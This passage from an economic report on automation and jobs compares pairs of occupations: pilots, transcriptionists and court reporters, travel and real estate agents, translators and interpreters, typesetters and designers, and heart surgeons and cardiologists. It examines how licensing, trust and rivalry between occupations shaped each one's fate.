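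The rule explains less of the pilots' success than it might seem to. A two-pilot minimum protects the second pilot's job only if airlines could otherwise manage with one. In 1981 nobody was proposing to fly large jets with a single pilot, and the second pilot had plenty to do. The minimum began to matter only when manufacturers started designing aircraft for fewer than two.

### Flying with fewer than two

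European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone for part of the cruise on long flights while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of the idea, and the study ended in 2025.

Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) drew on interviews, a survey and two simulator experiments for *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*. They concluded that nobody can currently show that flying with one pilot at the controls would be as safe as flying with two. It is hard to detect that a lone pilot has become ill. In an earlier simulator study, a fellow pilot took about 90 seconds on average to notice, and the sensors the researchers examined were slower and less accurate. People also think less clearly for up to 35 minutes after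 waking, which is a problem if the resting pilot is needed in an emergency. Using the toilet is difficult too, because the lone pilot cannot leave the seat.

A pilot flying alone also has nobody to check their decisions. In one simulator scenario, the lone pilot made a mistake when choosing an airport to divert to and corrected it only after the other pilot returned. The manufacturers had not shared details of their planned systems, so the finding applies to today's cockpits and doesn't rule out a better design.

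The study also found that letting one pilot sleep while the other flies would save an airline almost nothing under current law. European rules limit how long each pilot may be on duty, so long flights carry extra pilots. For larger savings, manufacturers would need regulators to change the duty limits as well as the two-pilot minimum.

EASA now plans to test new cockpit technology in normal two-pilot flights first, and it has postponed a decision on smaller crews to the end of the decade, according to FlightGlobal's *EASA expects longer timeline to decision on reduced-crew operations in cockpit*. In the United States, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the FAA withdrew exemptions that had let one pilot fly certain older Cessna Citation business jets, citing safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance". The FAA had also found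 a higher accident rate when one pilot flew some of these aircraft. A month later it was open to restoring single-pilot flights with extra training and possibly changes to the aircraft, according to *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations* (Daleo, 2026). Old business jets have far less automation than a new airliner, so their accidents are weak evidence of what an airline could do with one pilot.

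Unions are defending the two-pilot minimum. In 2018 the US House of Representatives passed a proposal to fund research on cargo flights with one pilot or a remote one. Freeze writes that ALPA's campaign against it produced more than 5,000 messages to Congress in two days, and that Congress dropped the proposal. In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation, whose members include cabin crew and air traffic controllers, joined the pilots' campaign, according to its *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*. Pilots have an interest in keeping the jobs, and manufacturers have an interest in selling aircraft that need fewer pilots. The European researchers had neither interest, and they also found no adequate replacement for the second pilot.

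### Medical transcriptionists and court reporters

Medical transcriptionists type up what doctors dictate, and court reporters take down every word of a hearing, usually on a stenotype, a machine that records syllables as groups of keys. Both turn speech into text, but in different workplaces, so they are a less closely matched pair than pilots and engineers. Speech recognition can now do much of this work.

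The Bureau's occupational handbooks give job counts on a consistent basis for both occupations until 2016. In 2018 officials added live captioners to the court reporters' category, so later counts aren't comparable.

| | Medical transcriptionists | Court reporters |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs, 2008 | 105,200 | 21,500 |
| Jobs, 2016 | 57,400 | 19,600 |
| Change | −45% | −9% |
| Median pay, 2010 | $32,900 | $47,700 |
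| Median pay, 2024 | $37,550 | $67,310 |
| Change after inflation | −21% | −2% |

Court reporters did much better than transcriptionists, but they did not grow, and their pay only roughly kept up with prices.

Different rules make medical records and court transcripts legally valid. US hospitals must have a doctor or another responsible clinician authenticate each entry in a patient's record, but the rules don't specify who or what types it, so a hospital can replace the transcriptionist without affecting the record's validity. In many courts, the reporter's certificate makes a transcript official, and an appeal court relies on that transcript to decide whether the trial judge made a mistake.

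Speech recognition probably accounts for only part of the 45% fall for transcriptionists. In 2009 Congress approved large subsidies for electronic health records, and within about six years nearly all US hospitals had them. Doctors began filling in templates and typing notes themselves, which left less dictation to transcribe, much as phones reduced visits to bank tellers. Hospitals had also been sending recordings to cheaper typists in India since the 1990s, which they could do because transcriptionists need no US licence. Speech recognition also suited hospitals, where one doctor speaks into a microphone, better than courtrooms, where people interrupt each other.

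The law on court records varies by jurisdiction. Federal judges have been able to choose sound recording instead of a reporter since the 1980s, and Alaska's trial courts have relied on recordings since around the time it became a state. California has long allowed recording for minor offences and smaller civil cases but barred it in most others. When a party asks for a certified transcript, someone usually still has to produce it from the recording, so recording moves some of the work from a reporter in the room to a transcriber elsewhere.

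California also shows the limits of this protection, because the law preserved demand for reporters but couldn't ensure that enough people qualified. A stenographic reporter there must take dictation at 200 words a minute with 97.5% accuracy, and many students never reach that speed. The number of active licences fell by about a fifth over roughly a decade, as older reporters retired and too few new ones replaced them. This makes the small fall in court reporters' jobs hard to interpret, because some of it reflects courts that wanted to hire and could not. Flat median pay doesn't rule out a shortage, because courts set salaries through public budgets, which respond slowly.

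### How long protection lasts and who pays

The weight rule of 1948 guaranteed flight engineers a place on new types of large airliner for 17 years, and the contracts requiring a third crew member on the 737 lasted up to 13 years. Flight engineers kept working well after both had ended, because older jets needed someone at the panel until airlines retired them. The two-pilot minimum has lasted longer, probably in part because it applies to every airline, so no competitor can undercut the others by ignoring it.

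Passengers and airlines pay for an extra crew member, but the cost is spread over many tickets, and passengers benefit if the second pilot prevents accidents. With court reporters, the cost falls on fewer people. When a court has no reporter and is not allowed to record, people who can afford it hire a private reporter, which can cost thousands of dollars a day for a trial. The rest may have no transcript, which makes an appeal very difficult. Los Angeles County's court counted more than 525,000 hearings without a verbatim record between January 2023 and June 2024, in areas such as family law and probate. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that courts must provide a reporter on request to people too poor to pay, but that is hard to do when there are too few reporters to hire.

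The shortage has weakened the rule. In September 2024 the Los Angeles court's presiding judge allowed recording in some civil, family and probate hearings if fundamental rights were at stake and no reporter was available. California also began licensing voice writers in 2022. They repeat everything said in court into a microphone for speech recognition software to transcribe. Voice writers need less training than stenographers, so the change made the job easier to enter, though the state still required a licensed person.

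## Trust, accountability and the wish for a person

No law makes Americans book flights through a travel agent or sell a house through a real estate agent. Once they could do both online, many stopped using travel agents, while most kept using real estate agents. Customers have several separate reasons to prefer a person, often lumped together as trust, and not all of them weaken when machines improve.

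### Four reasons to pay for a person

A buyer may be unable to judge the quality of the work. For example, a company may order a contract in a language none of its staff can read. A mistake may be costly. The buyer may want someone to answer for a mistake by paying for the damage or losing a licence. Or the buyer may like dealing with a person.

Suppose a translator charges $100 for a contract and makes a serious error in 0.5% of contracts, while software costs $5 and makes one in 2%. Paying the extra $95 lowers the risk of a serious error by 1.5 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if such an error would cost more than about $6,300 (95 ÷ 0.015). The table repeats the calculation with one assumption changed at a time, and then for software that is as accurate as the translator.

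| Assumption | Translator worth paying if an error costs more than | Same, once the software is as accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer knows both error rates | $6,300 | Never worth it |
| Buyer believes the software errs in 10% of contracts | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Translator's insurer pays for errors, software's maker doesn't | $4,750 | $19,000 |
| Buyer would pay $60 extra to deal with a person | $2,300 | Never worth it |

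Improvements in software persuade buyers who know its error rates. Buyers who wrongly think it unreliable need information about it or experience using it. Those who want compensation for errors will keep using a human translator when the risks are large, until the software's maker offers a guarantee, as the maker of the eye-screening program IDx-DR did. Some buyers prefer dealing with a person however accurate the software is, but price can still outweigh that preference.

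An experiment could separate these reasons by varying one factor at a time: the error rate, how serious a mistake would be, who would bear the consequences, or whether a person is present. Most surveys vary several of these at once or none of them.

### Which jobs people want kept human

In the broadest survey, reported in Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations. Each person rated a sample of occupations twice, first for AI as it was in 2025 and then for an imagined AI that did the job better than people and cost less. Support for automation rose from 30% of occupations in the first case to 58% in the second.

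Another 12% of occupations stayed off-limits however good the AI was, according to the paper's abstract, which the economist Alvin Roth reproduces on his blog Market Designer in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026). On a seven-point scale of moral repugnance, clergy scored 5.91, childcare workers 5.86 and marriage and family therapists 5.64, while file clerks scored 2.17. Administrative law judges (5.62) and athletes (5.52) also scored high, which suggests that the scale combines different objections. People may want a judge who can be held responsible more than one who is warm, and spectators watch athletes because the athletes are human.

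For most occupations, better and cheaper AI would overcome the public's resistance. The survey can't show whether quality or price mattered more, because the imagined AI improved on both. Each occupation received only about 25 ratings, so the ranking of any single one is rough. The respondents spent no money, and many were judging services they had never bought.

Two other surveys suggest that people care a lot about keeping a person in charge. In *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025), respondents gave AI hiring decisions without human review an average acceptability rating of 2.73 and AI medical advice without a health professional 2.98. They were more accepting of replacing a worker with a more efficient AI (3.68) and of a robot that lectures in place of a teacher (3.72). In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), respondents on average trusted teams of people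 and AI (3.43) about as much as human workers (3.41), and more than AI alone (3.02). Keeping a person on the team would protect the occupation but, as under a certification rule, only a fraction of its hours.

Trust was also only part of what people wanted. In the same survey, each extra point of trust in AI went with about 0.47 points more willingness to automate. At that rate, closing the whole trust gap between AI and human workers would raise willingness by less than 0.2 points on a five-point scale. Even that may overstate the effect, because the estimate is a correlation.

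People sometimes trust a machine more because it has nothing to gain. In one experiment in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), 302 participants were asked to consider AI in one of two roles, either making moral decisions or checking that others followed moral rules. They found it more acceptable as a checker. Of those who considered that role, 35% mentioned AI's lack of ulterior motives, compared with 18% of the other group. Workers paid on commission may therefore be more vulnerable to automation, because customers can suspect their motives.

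### Travel agents and real estate agents

Before the web, travel agents and real estate agents both earned commission partly by giving customers information that was hard to get otherwise. Travel agents could see fares and free seats, and real estate agents could see which homes were for sale. Expedia and other travel sites opened in the mid-1990s, as did the first large property sites. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational handbooks give the following counts, which include self-employed people.

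| Jobs | Travel agents | Real estate brokers and sales agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 135,000 | 432,000 |
| 2010 | 82,800 | 466,100 |
| 2016 | 81,700 | 444,100 |
| Change, 2000–2016 | −39% | +3% |

The number of real estate agents stayed roughly level. Total US employment rose about 7% over the same years, so both occupations shrank relative to the workforce, travel agents by much more.

Trust could explain the gap between estate agents and travel agents. A home is the most expensive thing most people ever buy, and they buy one so rarely that they learn little from experience. Travellers can check a flight's date and price on the screen, and a mistake costs them a few hundred dollars. Trust would also explain why the remaining travel agents mostly plan expensive trips, where more can go wrong.

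Research on house sales gives people reason to be wary of their agents. In a 2008 study of nearly 100,000 sales near Chicago, Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson found that agents sold their own homes for 3.7% more than clients' comparable homes and left them on the market 9.5 days longer. An agent who keeps 1.5% of the price gains only $150 from an extra $10,000, so has an incentive to recommend an early offer. In Madison, Wisconsin, Igal Hendel, Aviv Nevo and François Ortalo-Magné found in 2009 that owners who sold through a for-sale-by-owner website got about as good a price as those who used an agent, although their homes took longer to sell. Sellers might reasonably pay an agent for speed or less worry, but if they were paying for a higher price, many had misjudged what they would get.

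Airline commissions are the main rival explanation for the travel agents' decline. Airlines had paid agents 10% of the fare. Delta capped the payment on domestic tickets in 1995, and the big airlines cut the rate to 8% in 1997 and 5% in 1999, then stopped paying standard commissions in 2002. An agent's income on a $400 ticket fell from $40 to $20 by 1999 and to nothing in 2002. Agents had to start charging customers a fee, which customers could avoid by buying the same ticket on the airline's website. The first cap came before online booking, so the internet did not start the cuts, but it probably let the airlines end commissions, because by 2002 they could reach passengers without an agent. Travel also slumped after the attacks of September 2001.

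Real estate agents kept control of how sellers advertised. Local brokers pool their listings in a shared database, the multiple listing service, and normally only members can add a home. Websites later showed most of these listings to the public, so agents lost their private knowledge but still controlled which homes were added. Sellers also customarily offered a commission to the buyer's agent, so an owner who sold without an agent often saved only half the usual fee. In 2024 the National Association of Realtors, the main trade body, settled a lawsuit by agreeing to remove those offers from the databases. Changes in the number of agents since then are a better test of this explanation than the previous twenty years.

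Licensing protects real estate agents less than it seems to. Every state licenses them, while few require more than registration from travel agents. But owners may sell their own homes without a licence, and the course is short enough that agents are not scarce. The licence can still slow down a company that wants to sell other people's homes with software instead of agents.

The number of real estate agents also depends on the housing market. Membership of the National Association of Realtors fell from about 1.36 million in 2006 to about 1 million in 2012, so a comparison with travel agents can mislead if it starts or ends in the wrong year. Commission cuts best fit the timing of the travel agents' losses, nearly all of which came before 2010. Trust and control of listings would both favour real estate agents, and comparing only these two occupations can't separate their effects.

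### Translators and interpreters in one count

Translators work on written text, usually with time to correct it. Interpreters convey speech or sign language while people are talking, often in the same room. If presence and trust protect an occupation, interpreters should have fared better than translators, especially since machine translation reached text first. US statistics put the two in one category, so they are hard to compare.

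Employment in the two occupations together grew for years after free machine translation appeared. *If AI is so good, why are there still so many jobs*, a 2024 NPR report carried by Michigan Public, says it rose 49.4% between 2008 and 2018 and attributes the growth mainly to globalisation. Household data showed a further 11% rise between 2020 and 2023. The chief executive of Duolingo, the language-learning company, said it has people translate every button in its app because a mistake there would be too serious, while elsewhere they check the machine's work.

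The recent numbers are much worse. According to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, the two occupations' share of US employment is almost 20% below its peak, and typical pay has fallen below the average for all workers. The newspaper dates the slowdown to about 2010, when Google Translate became popular, which is hard to reconcile with the 49.4%. Its data cover only employees, while the other count may include freelancers, which could explain some of the difference.

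Llanos-Paredes and Frey, of Oxford University, tried to isolate the effect of machine translation. They divided the United States into 695 local labour markets and tested whether employment of translators and interpreters grew more slowly where people took up Google Translate faster after its release as an app in 2010. They measured take-up by how much people in each area searched for the service.

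A simple comparison of areas could mislead in either direction. For example, an area with many immigrants or exporters may both search for Google Translate more and hire more interpreters, which would hide any harm to translators. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects how much an area uses machine translation but should not affect its translators in any other way. They also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none. The negative relationship remained after these checks.

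Employment growth fell by about 0.7 percentage points for each 1% rise in the use of machine translation, according to Coconote's *AI Impact on Translation Jobs* (2025), a set of notes on the research. Frey estimates in *AI and the Need for Translations and Foreign Language Skills* that this prevented about 28,000 jobs from being created between 2010 and 2023. The occupation could still have been growing over that period. Job advertisements asking for Spanish, Chinese, German, French or Japanese also grew more slowly in the areas that used machine translation most. This makes the result more believable because the effect also appears among bilingual staff who are not translators.

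The national total is less certain than the local pattern. Translators work by email, so when a New York firm starts using Google Translate, the translator who loses the order may live in Ohio. A comparison of local markets misses that loss, which makes the estimated loss too small. It also misses any extra work that cheaper translation created everywhere at once, for example by increasing trade, which makes the estimated loss too large. The mix of occupations also affects the estimate, because hospital and court interpreters depend more on local customers than translators do. The study is good evidence that machine translation reduced the growth of language work, but it provides no evidence on whether translators lost more than interpreters.

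### Looking for separate counts

Australia counts translators and interpreters separately. Jobs and Skills Australia's *Translators* and *Interpreters* pages report 1,700 translators and 3,900 interpreters in the 2021 census. Neither page gives a growth rate, so the figures show only that interpreting was the larger occupation.

The European Commission's translation department employs no interpreters. Its permanent staff fell from about 2,450 in 2013 to about 2,000 in 2023, according to press figures quoted in a post on a translators' forum, *Who killed the EU’s translators?* (CafeTran Trainer, 2023). It had 1,944 staff in 2024 (European Commission, *Translating for Europe*, 2025) and 1,895 in 2025 (European Commission, *Key figures for 2025*, 2026), about 23% fewer than in 2013. From 2017 to 2025, the Commission's machine translation service went from 19 million pages a year to 890 million.

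Machine translation is one of several possible causes. EU institutions agreed to cut 5% of their posts between 2013 and 2017, the department also sends work to outside firms, and about a third of its staff are managers and support workers. The Commission's interpreters belong to another department, and a matching series for them would be the clearest comparison available.

Research on online freelancing covers only translators. In 2016 and 2017, Google switched to much better machine translation, based on neural networks, one group of languages at a time. *AI-Driven Labor Substitution* compares language pairs before and after the switch, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that the switch reduced sales of routine translations by 13% to 20%. After the release of ChatGPT, freelance translators accepted 9% fewer jobs than comparable freelancers in construction design, according to *Has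 the Inflection Point Arrived?* (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, 2023). The Financial Times cites a drop of almost half in new translation projects on the main platforms over the two years after ChatGPT, but that figure has no comparison group, so it includes any general slump in online work.

Trade surveys also show lost work. In one by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, 36% of translators said they had lost work to AI, according to *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026). People who have lost work are probably keener to answer such a survey.

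The evidence on interpreters is thinner. Huxiu's *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, covers both jobs through interviews with four practitioners. High-end translation rates fell from 350–500 yuan per thousand characters to a general rate of 150–200 yuan or less, and interpreting orders fell by at least 20% as organisers of smaller events switched to AI subtitles. One company founder now charges up to 8,000 yuan a day for medical interpreting, compared with 3,500 yuan a day for interpreting in 2017. But she has since moved into a specialist market, the pandemic stopped most in-person events, and foreign companies have cut back in China.

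Thompson (2026) reports in *Interpreters Are Suffering Worse Working Conditions as Employers Integrate AI* that US employees of LanguageLine Solutions, a large interpreting company, still have their jobs but describe heavier workloads, erratic schedules and burnout. In Europe, public services lack trained interpreters for less common languages, according to Slator's *EU-Funded Project Unveils New Public Services Interpreting Platform*. A shortage in some languages doesn't show that the occupation is growing.

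So the evidence does not establish that translators and interpreters have fared differently. Translators have clearly lost work. Interpreters may have lost less, but no data series that counts them separately over time shows this, and the Chinese account describes both occupations as declining.

### How long buyers hold out

Text translation shows how quickly buyers can stop insisting that a person do the work. Many agencies now have software produce a first draft and pay a translator to correct it, a service called post-editing. In 2023 it cost customers about 40% less than ordinary translation, according to the journalist Timothy B. Lee, quoted in Chemjobber (2023). Lee noted that clients in law and medicine still paid for human translation because errors in those fields were so expensive. By 2024 post-editing was the industry's dominant method, according to Kent State University's *Is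 AI Replacing Translators?*.

Translators' pay has fallen by much more than 40% in some cases. One agency cut its rate for subtitles from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video, according to the Financial Times, so a translator has to work more than three times as fast to earn as much. Experienced translators told the newspaper that they refuse such work, and less skilled people are taking their place. That fits Autor and Thompson's prediction for an occupation whose expert task is automated, except that employment has fallen as well as pay, and newcomers have not made up for the lost demand.

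Some companies are now dropping the human check too, because the machine's version satisfies them. They are probably not just accepting worse work for less money, since the software has also improved. With subtitles, the company that chooses the cheaper service has little reason to pay to avoid mistakes, because they affect the viewers instead.

The same choice now arises in interpreting. Live speech translation has become an ordinary consumer product, and Apple added it to its AirPods in 2025. *When the Client Asks You to Provide AI Interpreting* (2026), a post on the interpreters' blog The Professional Interpreter, describes a client who asked for a new quote with AI in place of the booth interpreters. The blogger, an interpreter, refused and explained the risks. In another post, *Interpreters Who Remain Silent Out of Fear of Losing a Client* (2026), two colleagues hear a rumour that a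 longtime client may make the same request. These are anecdotes from someone whose income depends on human interpreting, but clients evidently consider the software good enough to ask about.

Many interpreters use automated translation themselves. Intercall, a program that displays a live transcript and translation while an interpreter works, has more than 3,000 users in 18 countries, according to company figures in *Built to assist, not replace* (Antonyan, 2026). It is meant to catch the names, numbers and terms that interpreters miss under pressure.

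The Professional Interpreter's *AI and Fraud in the Booth* (2026) reports that people hired as conference interpreters at two recent events simply read out AI translations from their screens. Colleagues in the other booths noticed the long delays, wrong names and places, and muddled cultural references. Those mistakes are evidence that live AI translation was still worse than a good interpreter at the end of 2026. But the people who noticed them were professionals, and a client who needs an interpreter usually can't compare the two languages. Clients who hear about such cases may look harder for interpreters they can trust, or they may buy the software directly and save the fee.

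## Which occupation takes over the new tasks

Interpreters who read out machine translations still worked in the booth, but in other fields people in a neighbouring occupation learned to use the new machine and took over the work. When a machine does part of a job, somebody still has to run it, check its output and fit the result into everything else, and the employer need not choose the person who did the task before. One occupation can then shrink while its neighbour grows, even if customers buy no more than before.

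### Occupations as rivals

The sociologist Andrew Abbott built a theory of how occupations compete for work in his 1988 book *The System of Professions*. He uses the term "jurisdiction" for the link between an occupation and the work it controls, and argues that rivals contest most jurisdictions. Abbott (1998), in *Professionalism and the Future of Librarianship*, gives examples from the early twentieth-century United States. Psychiatrists moved out of the mental hospitals and took over the treatment of neurotic patients from neurologists. Lawyers lost the business of guaranteeing property titles to bankers' insurance companies, but took over bill collecting from non-lawyers. They also fought accountants over who could advise clients on the new income tax, and neither side won.

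Abbott considers a licence weak protection in these contests, because it doesn't help when new knowledge changes the work or when other occupations take parts of it. *The professions as an object of study* (2008), a blog post on his book, quotes his argument that any occupation can obtain a licence, but only one with abstract knowledge can "redefine its problems and tasks" and "defend them from interlopers". Doctors, for example, could describe hyperactivity in children as a medical condition and then treat it, whereas typists have no theory that would justify a claim to decide what a letter says.

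The theory explains past contests better than it predicts new ones, since it is easy to call an occupation's knowledge abstract once that occupation has won. Abbott says he is no prophet. In 1998 he thought that expertise built into things, such as legal forms and calculating machines, had mostly replaced only the most routine expert work, although typesetters had by then lost a craft that took years to learn.

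### One scanner in two hospitals

Abbott's contests lasted decades and covered whole countries, but neighbouring occupations also settle who does what within a single workplace. Stephen Barley, who studies work and organisations, observed this in two Massachusetts hospitals that bought the same kind of CT scanner, a machine that uses X-rays to make cross-sectional images of the body. He followed the radiologists and the technologists, who operate the equipment, for nearly nine months after the scanners came into use. He published the results in 1986, and Black, Carlile and Repenning retell them in detail in *A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation* (2004).

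The hospital that Barley called Suburban hired a radiologist and two technologists who already knew CT, and transferred in two technologists who didn't. By the end of the third week, the radiologist and technologists were solving problems together. Then five radiologists with no CT experience began rotating through. Technologists had to teach these doctors discreetly, and sometimes the doctors asked them what a scan showed. The embarrassed radiologists blamed the technologists for faults in the machine and eventually retreated to their office, so the technologists made most of the routine decisions about scanning.

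At Urban, two radiologists knew CT, and all eight technologists came from other kinds of imaging. The radiologists gave orders without reasons, contradicted themselves and often took over the controls. The technologists concluded that there was no method to learn and kept asking for directions, which convinced the radiologists that the technologists weren't trying. Later the hospital moved out the four technologists whom the doctors thought least competent and brought in inexperienced radiologists, as Suburban had done. This time doctors and technologists consulted each other, and the doctors stayed in the scanner area and kept more of the decisions.

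Black and colleagues attribute the difference to relative expertise. At Suburban, the technologists knew far more about the scanner than the new doctors did, while at Urban the gap was smaller. In their simulation of this, hospitals gained the benefits of the scanner fastest when the two groups had similar expertise in running it. They built the simulation from Barley's account, so its agreement with the two hospitals is not independent support for their explanation.

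Both hospitals had the same scanner but different staff, so hiring decisions made before the first patient arrived probably had a large effect on who ran it. Neither hospital officially let technologists take over diagnosis, so technologists and radiologists were competing over a limited set of tasks. Two departments are also a very small sample, although *Same technology, different outcome* (2010) notes that several studies have found one technology leading to very different arrangements in similar organisations. A national count of radiologists or technologists combines many such local outcomes, some of which will have gone in opposite directions.

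### Substitution in Bessen's data

To see whether such transfers show up across the whole economy, economists need a model in which firms can shift work between occupations. The earlier calculation for neighbouring occupations that share a product assumed instead that a firm needs a fixed amount of each occupation's work.

Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, lets firms substitute one occupation's work for another's. Call the two productivity factors A and B, and let σ be the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a firm shifts its mix of the two kinds of work when their relative price changes by one percent. With wages fixed, employment in the first occupation relative to the second changes by a factor of

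(A ÷ B)^(σ−1)

With the earlier productivity gains of 50% and 10%, A ÷ B is 1.5/1.1, or 1.36. If σ is 0, the firm can't substitute between the occupations, and the more automated one falls 27% relative to its neighbour, as it did before. If σ is 1, the ratio between them doesn't change. If σ is 2, the more automated occupation gains 36% relative to its neighbour. So a big productivity gain can help or hurt an occupation relative to its neighbour, depending on how easily the firm can shift work between them. Equal gains still leave the ratio unchanged, so substitution can make two equally exposed occupations fare differently only if one makes more use of the technology.

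Bessen estimated these effects for 317 US occupations in 243 industries between 1980 and 2013. He measured automation by the share of workers who used a computer at work.

| What changes | Change in annual growth of hours worked, in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the occupation uses a computer, instead of no one | +2.39 | 0.23 |
| Everyone in the industry uses a computer, instead of no one | −0.91 | 0.47 |
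| Both effects, at average levels of computer use | +0.45 | 0.17 |

About 70% of workers in the best-paid quarter of occupations used computers, against 17% in the worst-paid quarter. The first estimate implies that two occupations in the same industry with those shares would differ in growth by about 1.3 points a year. Over 33 years, the occupation with more computer use would grow by about half relative to the other. In the worst-paid quarter, where few workers used computers themselves, computers were associated with a net loss of 0.43% a year.

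The evidence that occupations using computers grew faster is much stronger than the evidence that they grew at their neighbours' expense. The industry estimate ranges from −0.80 to −1.18 across Bessen's three main versions and is not quite significant at the 5% level in any of them. The net gain of 0.45 also depends on his allowance for offshoring. The gain is close to zero without that allowance, or with separate allowances for each major industry group.

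The occupations that used computers heavily also mostly paid well and employed college graduates, so they may have grown for other reasons. Bessen found that computer use in one decade predicted growth in the next, while growth did not predict later computer use, but he still calls the analysis "not strictly causal". The estimates also cannot identify which occupation lost work to which.

Few of Bessen's examples involve a machine replacing everyone in a job. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, he found only one, elevator operators, whose disappearance by 2010 he could attribute largely to automation. His main example of work moving to a neighbouring occupation is typesetting.

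### Typesetters and graphic designers

Until the mid-1980s, a graphic designer drew a page and sent it to a typesetter with written instructions. The typesetter produced strips of type, which someone pasted onto a board. The designer marked corrections and sent the page back, often several times. Then in 1985 Apple released an affordable laser printer and the software company Aldus released PageMaker, a program for laying out pages on a Macintosh.

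| Step | Before | With desktop publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Typing the text | Typesetter | Author, on a word processor |
| Choosing line breaks and spacing | Typesetter, following the designer's instructions | Software, adjusted by the designer |
| Pasting type onto the page | Paste-up worker or compositor | Nobody |
| Making corrections | Typesetter, after the page came back | Designer, on screen |
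| Preparing film and printing plates | Workers at the printer | Fewer workers at the printer |

In Bessen's account, designers took over typesetting because they could make a correction and see it at once, so it made sense for them to use the software even though typesetters knew more about type. Typesetters had already begun losing work to word processing, which had taken their income from keyboarding, according to WhatTheyThink, a news site for the printing trade. The site reports that the number of US typesetting services peaked at more than 4,000 around 1990.

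Another WhatTheyThink column, by Joe Webb, uses government data to compare employment in 1987 with employment about two decades later.

| | 1987 | About two decades later |
|---|---|---|
| Employees of prepress shops, including typesetting firms | 70,000 | 25,000 |
| Employees of graphic design firms | 52,000 | 73,000 |
| Freelance graphic designers | 4,000 | 90,000 |

The two design rows add up to nearly three times as many people as before. But these figures count firms' employees, not everyone in an occupation, so they leave out typesetters at newspapers and designers in corporate marketing departments. Some of the freelancers may also have worked only part time.

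Occupational counts show the same trend, though their categories keep changing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 89,370 prepress technicians in 2002, a group that covers typesetting, paste-up, camera work and several other jobs. In the household survey, the number who worked full time fell from 57,000 in 2000 to 33,000 in 2006, according to FRED.

Designers gained jobs much more clearly than they gained pay. In 2002 the median prepress worker earned $14.98 an hour and the median graphic designer about $17.60. The designers' median was $61,300 a year in 2024, according to *Graphic Designers vs Desktop Publishers* on Singulariki, a comparison site that draws on the Bureau's data. That is about 4% less than in 2002 after inflation. The Bureau's employer survey did not collect wage data until 1996, so it has no figures for what either group earned before the technology arrived.

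The expertise model helps explain why pay didn't rise, since software took over the difficult part of typesetting and many more people could produce a decent page. But official statistics counted these newcomers as designers, so typesetting, which had lost its expert task, shrank while design grew.

Desktop publishing was one of several causes. Photographic typesetting had been replacing metal type, and the people who set it, since before 1980. From the mid-1990s companies wanted websites, which gave designers work that typesetters had never done. Commercial printing employment fell by about 230,000 in the decade after its 1998 peak, so prepress workers would have lost jobs no matter who laid out the pages.

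A third occupation, desktop publishing, at first seemed likely to get the work, but it has since shrunk. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 38,000 desktop publishers in 2000 and expected 67% growth by 2010, one of the fastest rates it projected. Employers now have only about 4,000. The Bureau's *Desktop Publishers* projects a further 14% fall by 2035, as graphic designers and others do the layout themselves.

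### Heart surgeons and cardiologists

Heart surgeons and cardiologists are neighbouring occupations that both had long training, high pay and a licence. When fat deposits narrow the arteries that supply the heart, a surgeon can open the chest and sew in a vessel from elsewhere in the body to carry blood around the blockage. Surgeons made this bypass operation routine in the 1970s. In 1977 Andreas Grüntzig, a cardiologist in Zurich, instead pushed a thin tube through an artery to the narrowed section and inflated a balloon to widen it. From the mid-1990s cardiologists usually left a stent, a small metal mesh tube, in place to hold the artery open.

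Before angioplasty, cardiologists were already threading tubes into the coronary arteries to inject dye and take X-ray pictures. When they found a blockage, they therefore had the patient on the table, the equipment in place and most of the skill needed to treat it. Surgeons received patients only after a cardiologist had referred them. Cardiologists also ran the laboratories where doctors learned angioplasty, and from 1999 the American Board of Internal Medicine offered them a separate certification in it. A surgeon who wanted to switch would have had to train in a competing department.

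Bypass surgery nevertheless kept growing for about two decades, because early balloons suited only simple blockages and more patients overall were getting treatment. It then fell quickly. Andrew Epstein and colleagues found in 2011 that US hospitals performed 1,742 bypass operations per million adults in 2001–02 and 1,081 in 2007–08, a drop of 38%. The rate for angioplasty, with or without stents, barely changed, from 3,827 to 3,667, so cardiologists were not simply gaining the patients surgeons lost. Better drugs and less smoking were probably reducing the need for both procedures, but nearly all of the fall was in bypass surgery.

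Trials comparing the two treatments do not support such a one-sided result for every patient. The BARI trial, which reported in 1996, enrolled 1,829 people with several narrowed arteries. After five years, about 89% of surgical patients and 86% of angioplasty patients were alive, a difference that could be due to chance. But 54% of the angioplasty group needed another procedure, compared with 8% of the surgical group. Among patients being treated for diabetes, 81% survived after surgery and 66% after angioplasty.

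Stents narrowed the gap with surgery but did not close it. The FREEDOM trial of 1,900 diabetic patients, published in 2012, compared surgery with drug-coated stents. Within five years, 18.7% of the surgical group had died or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 26.6% of the stent group, although strokes were more common after surgery. After five years in the SYNTAX trial, patients with simple blockages had done about equally well with either treatment, while those with complex blockages had done better with surgery.

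Referrals did not follow this evidence closely. Edward Hannan and colleagues compared cardiologists' recommendations in New York State between 2005 and 2007 with national guidelines. Where the guidelines called for surgery, cardiologists recommended it to 53% of patients and angioplasty to 34%. Where the guidelines accepted either, cardiologists recommended angioplasty to 93% of patients. They had a financial interest in that choice, but many patients would also have chosen a small puncture over an opened chest, and the data can't separate these two influences.

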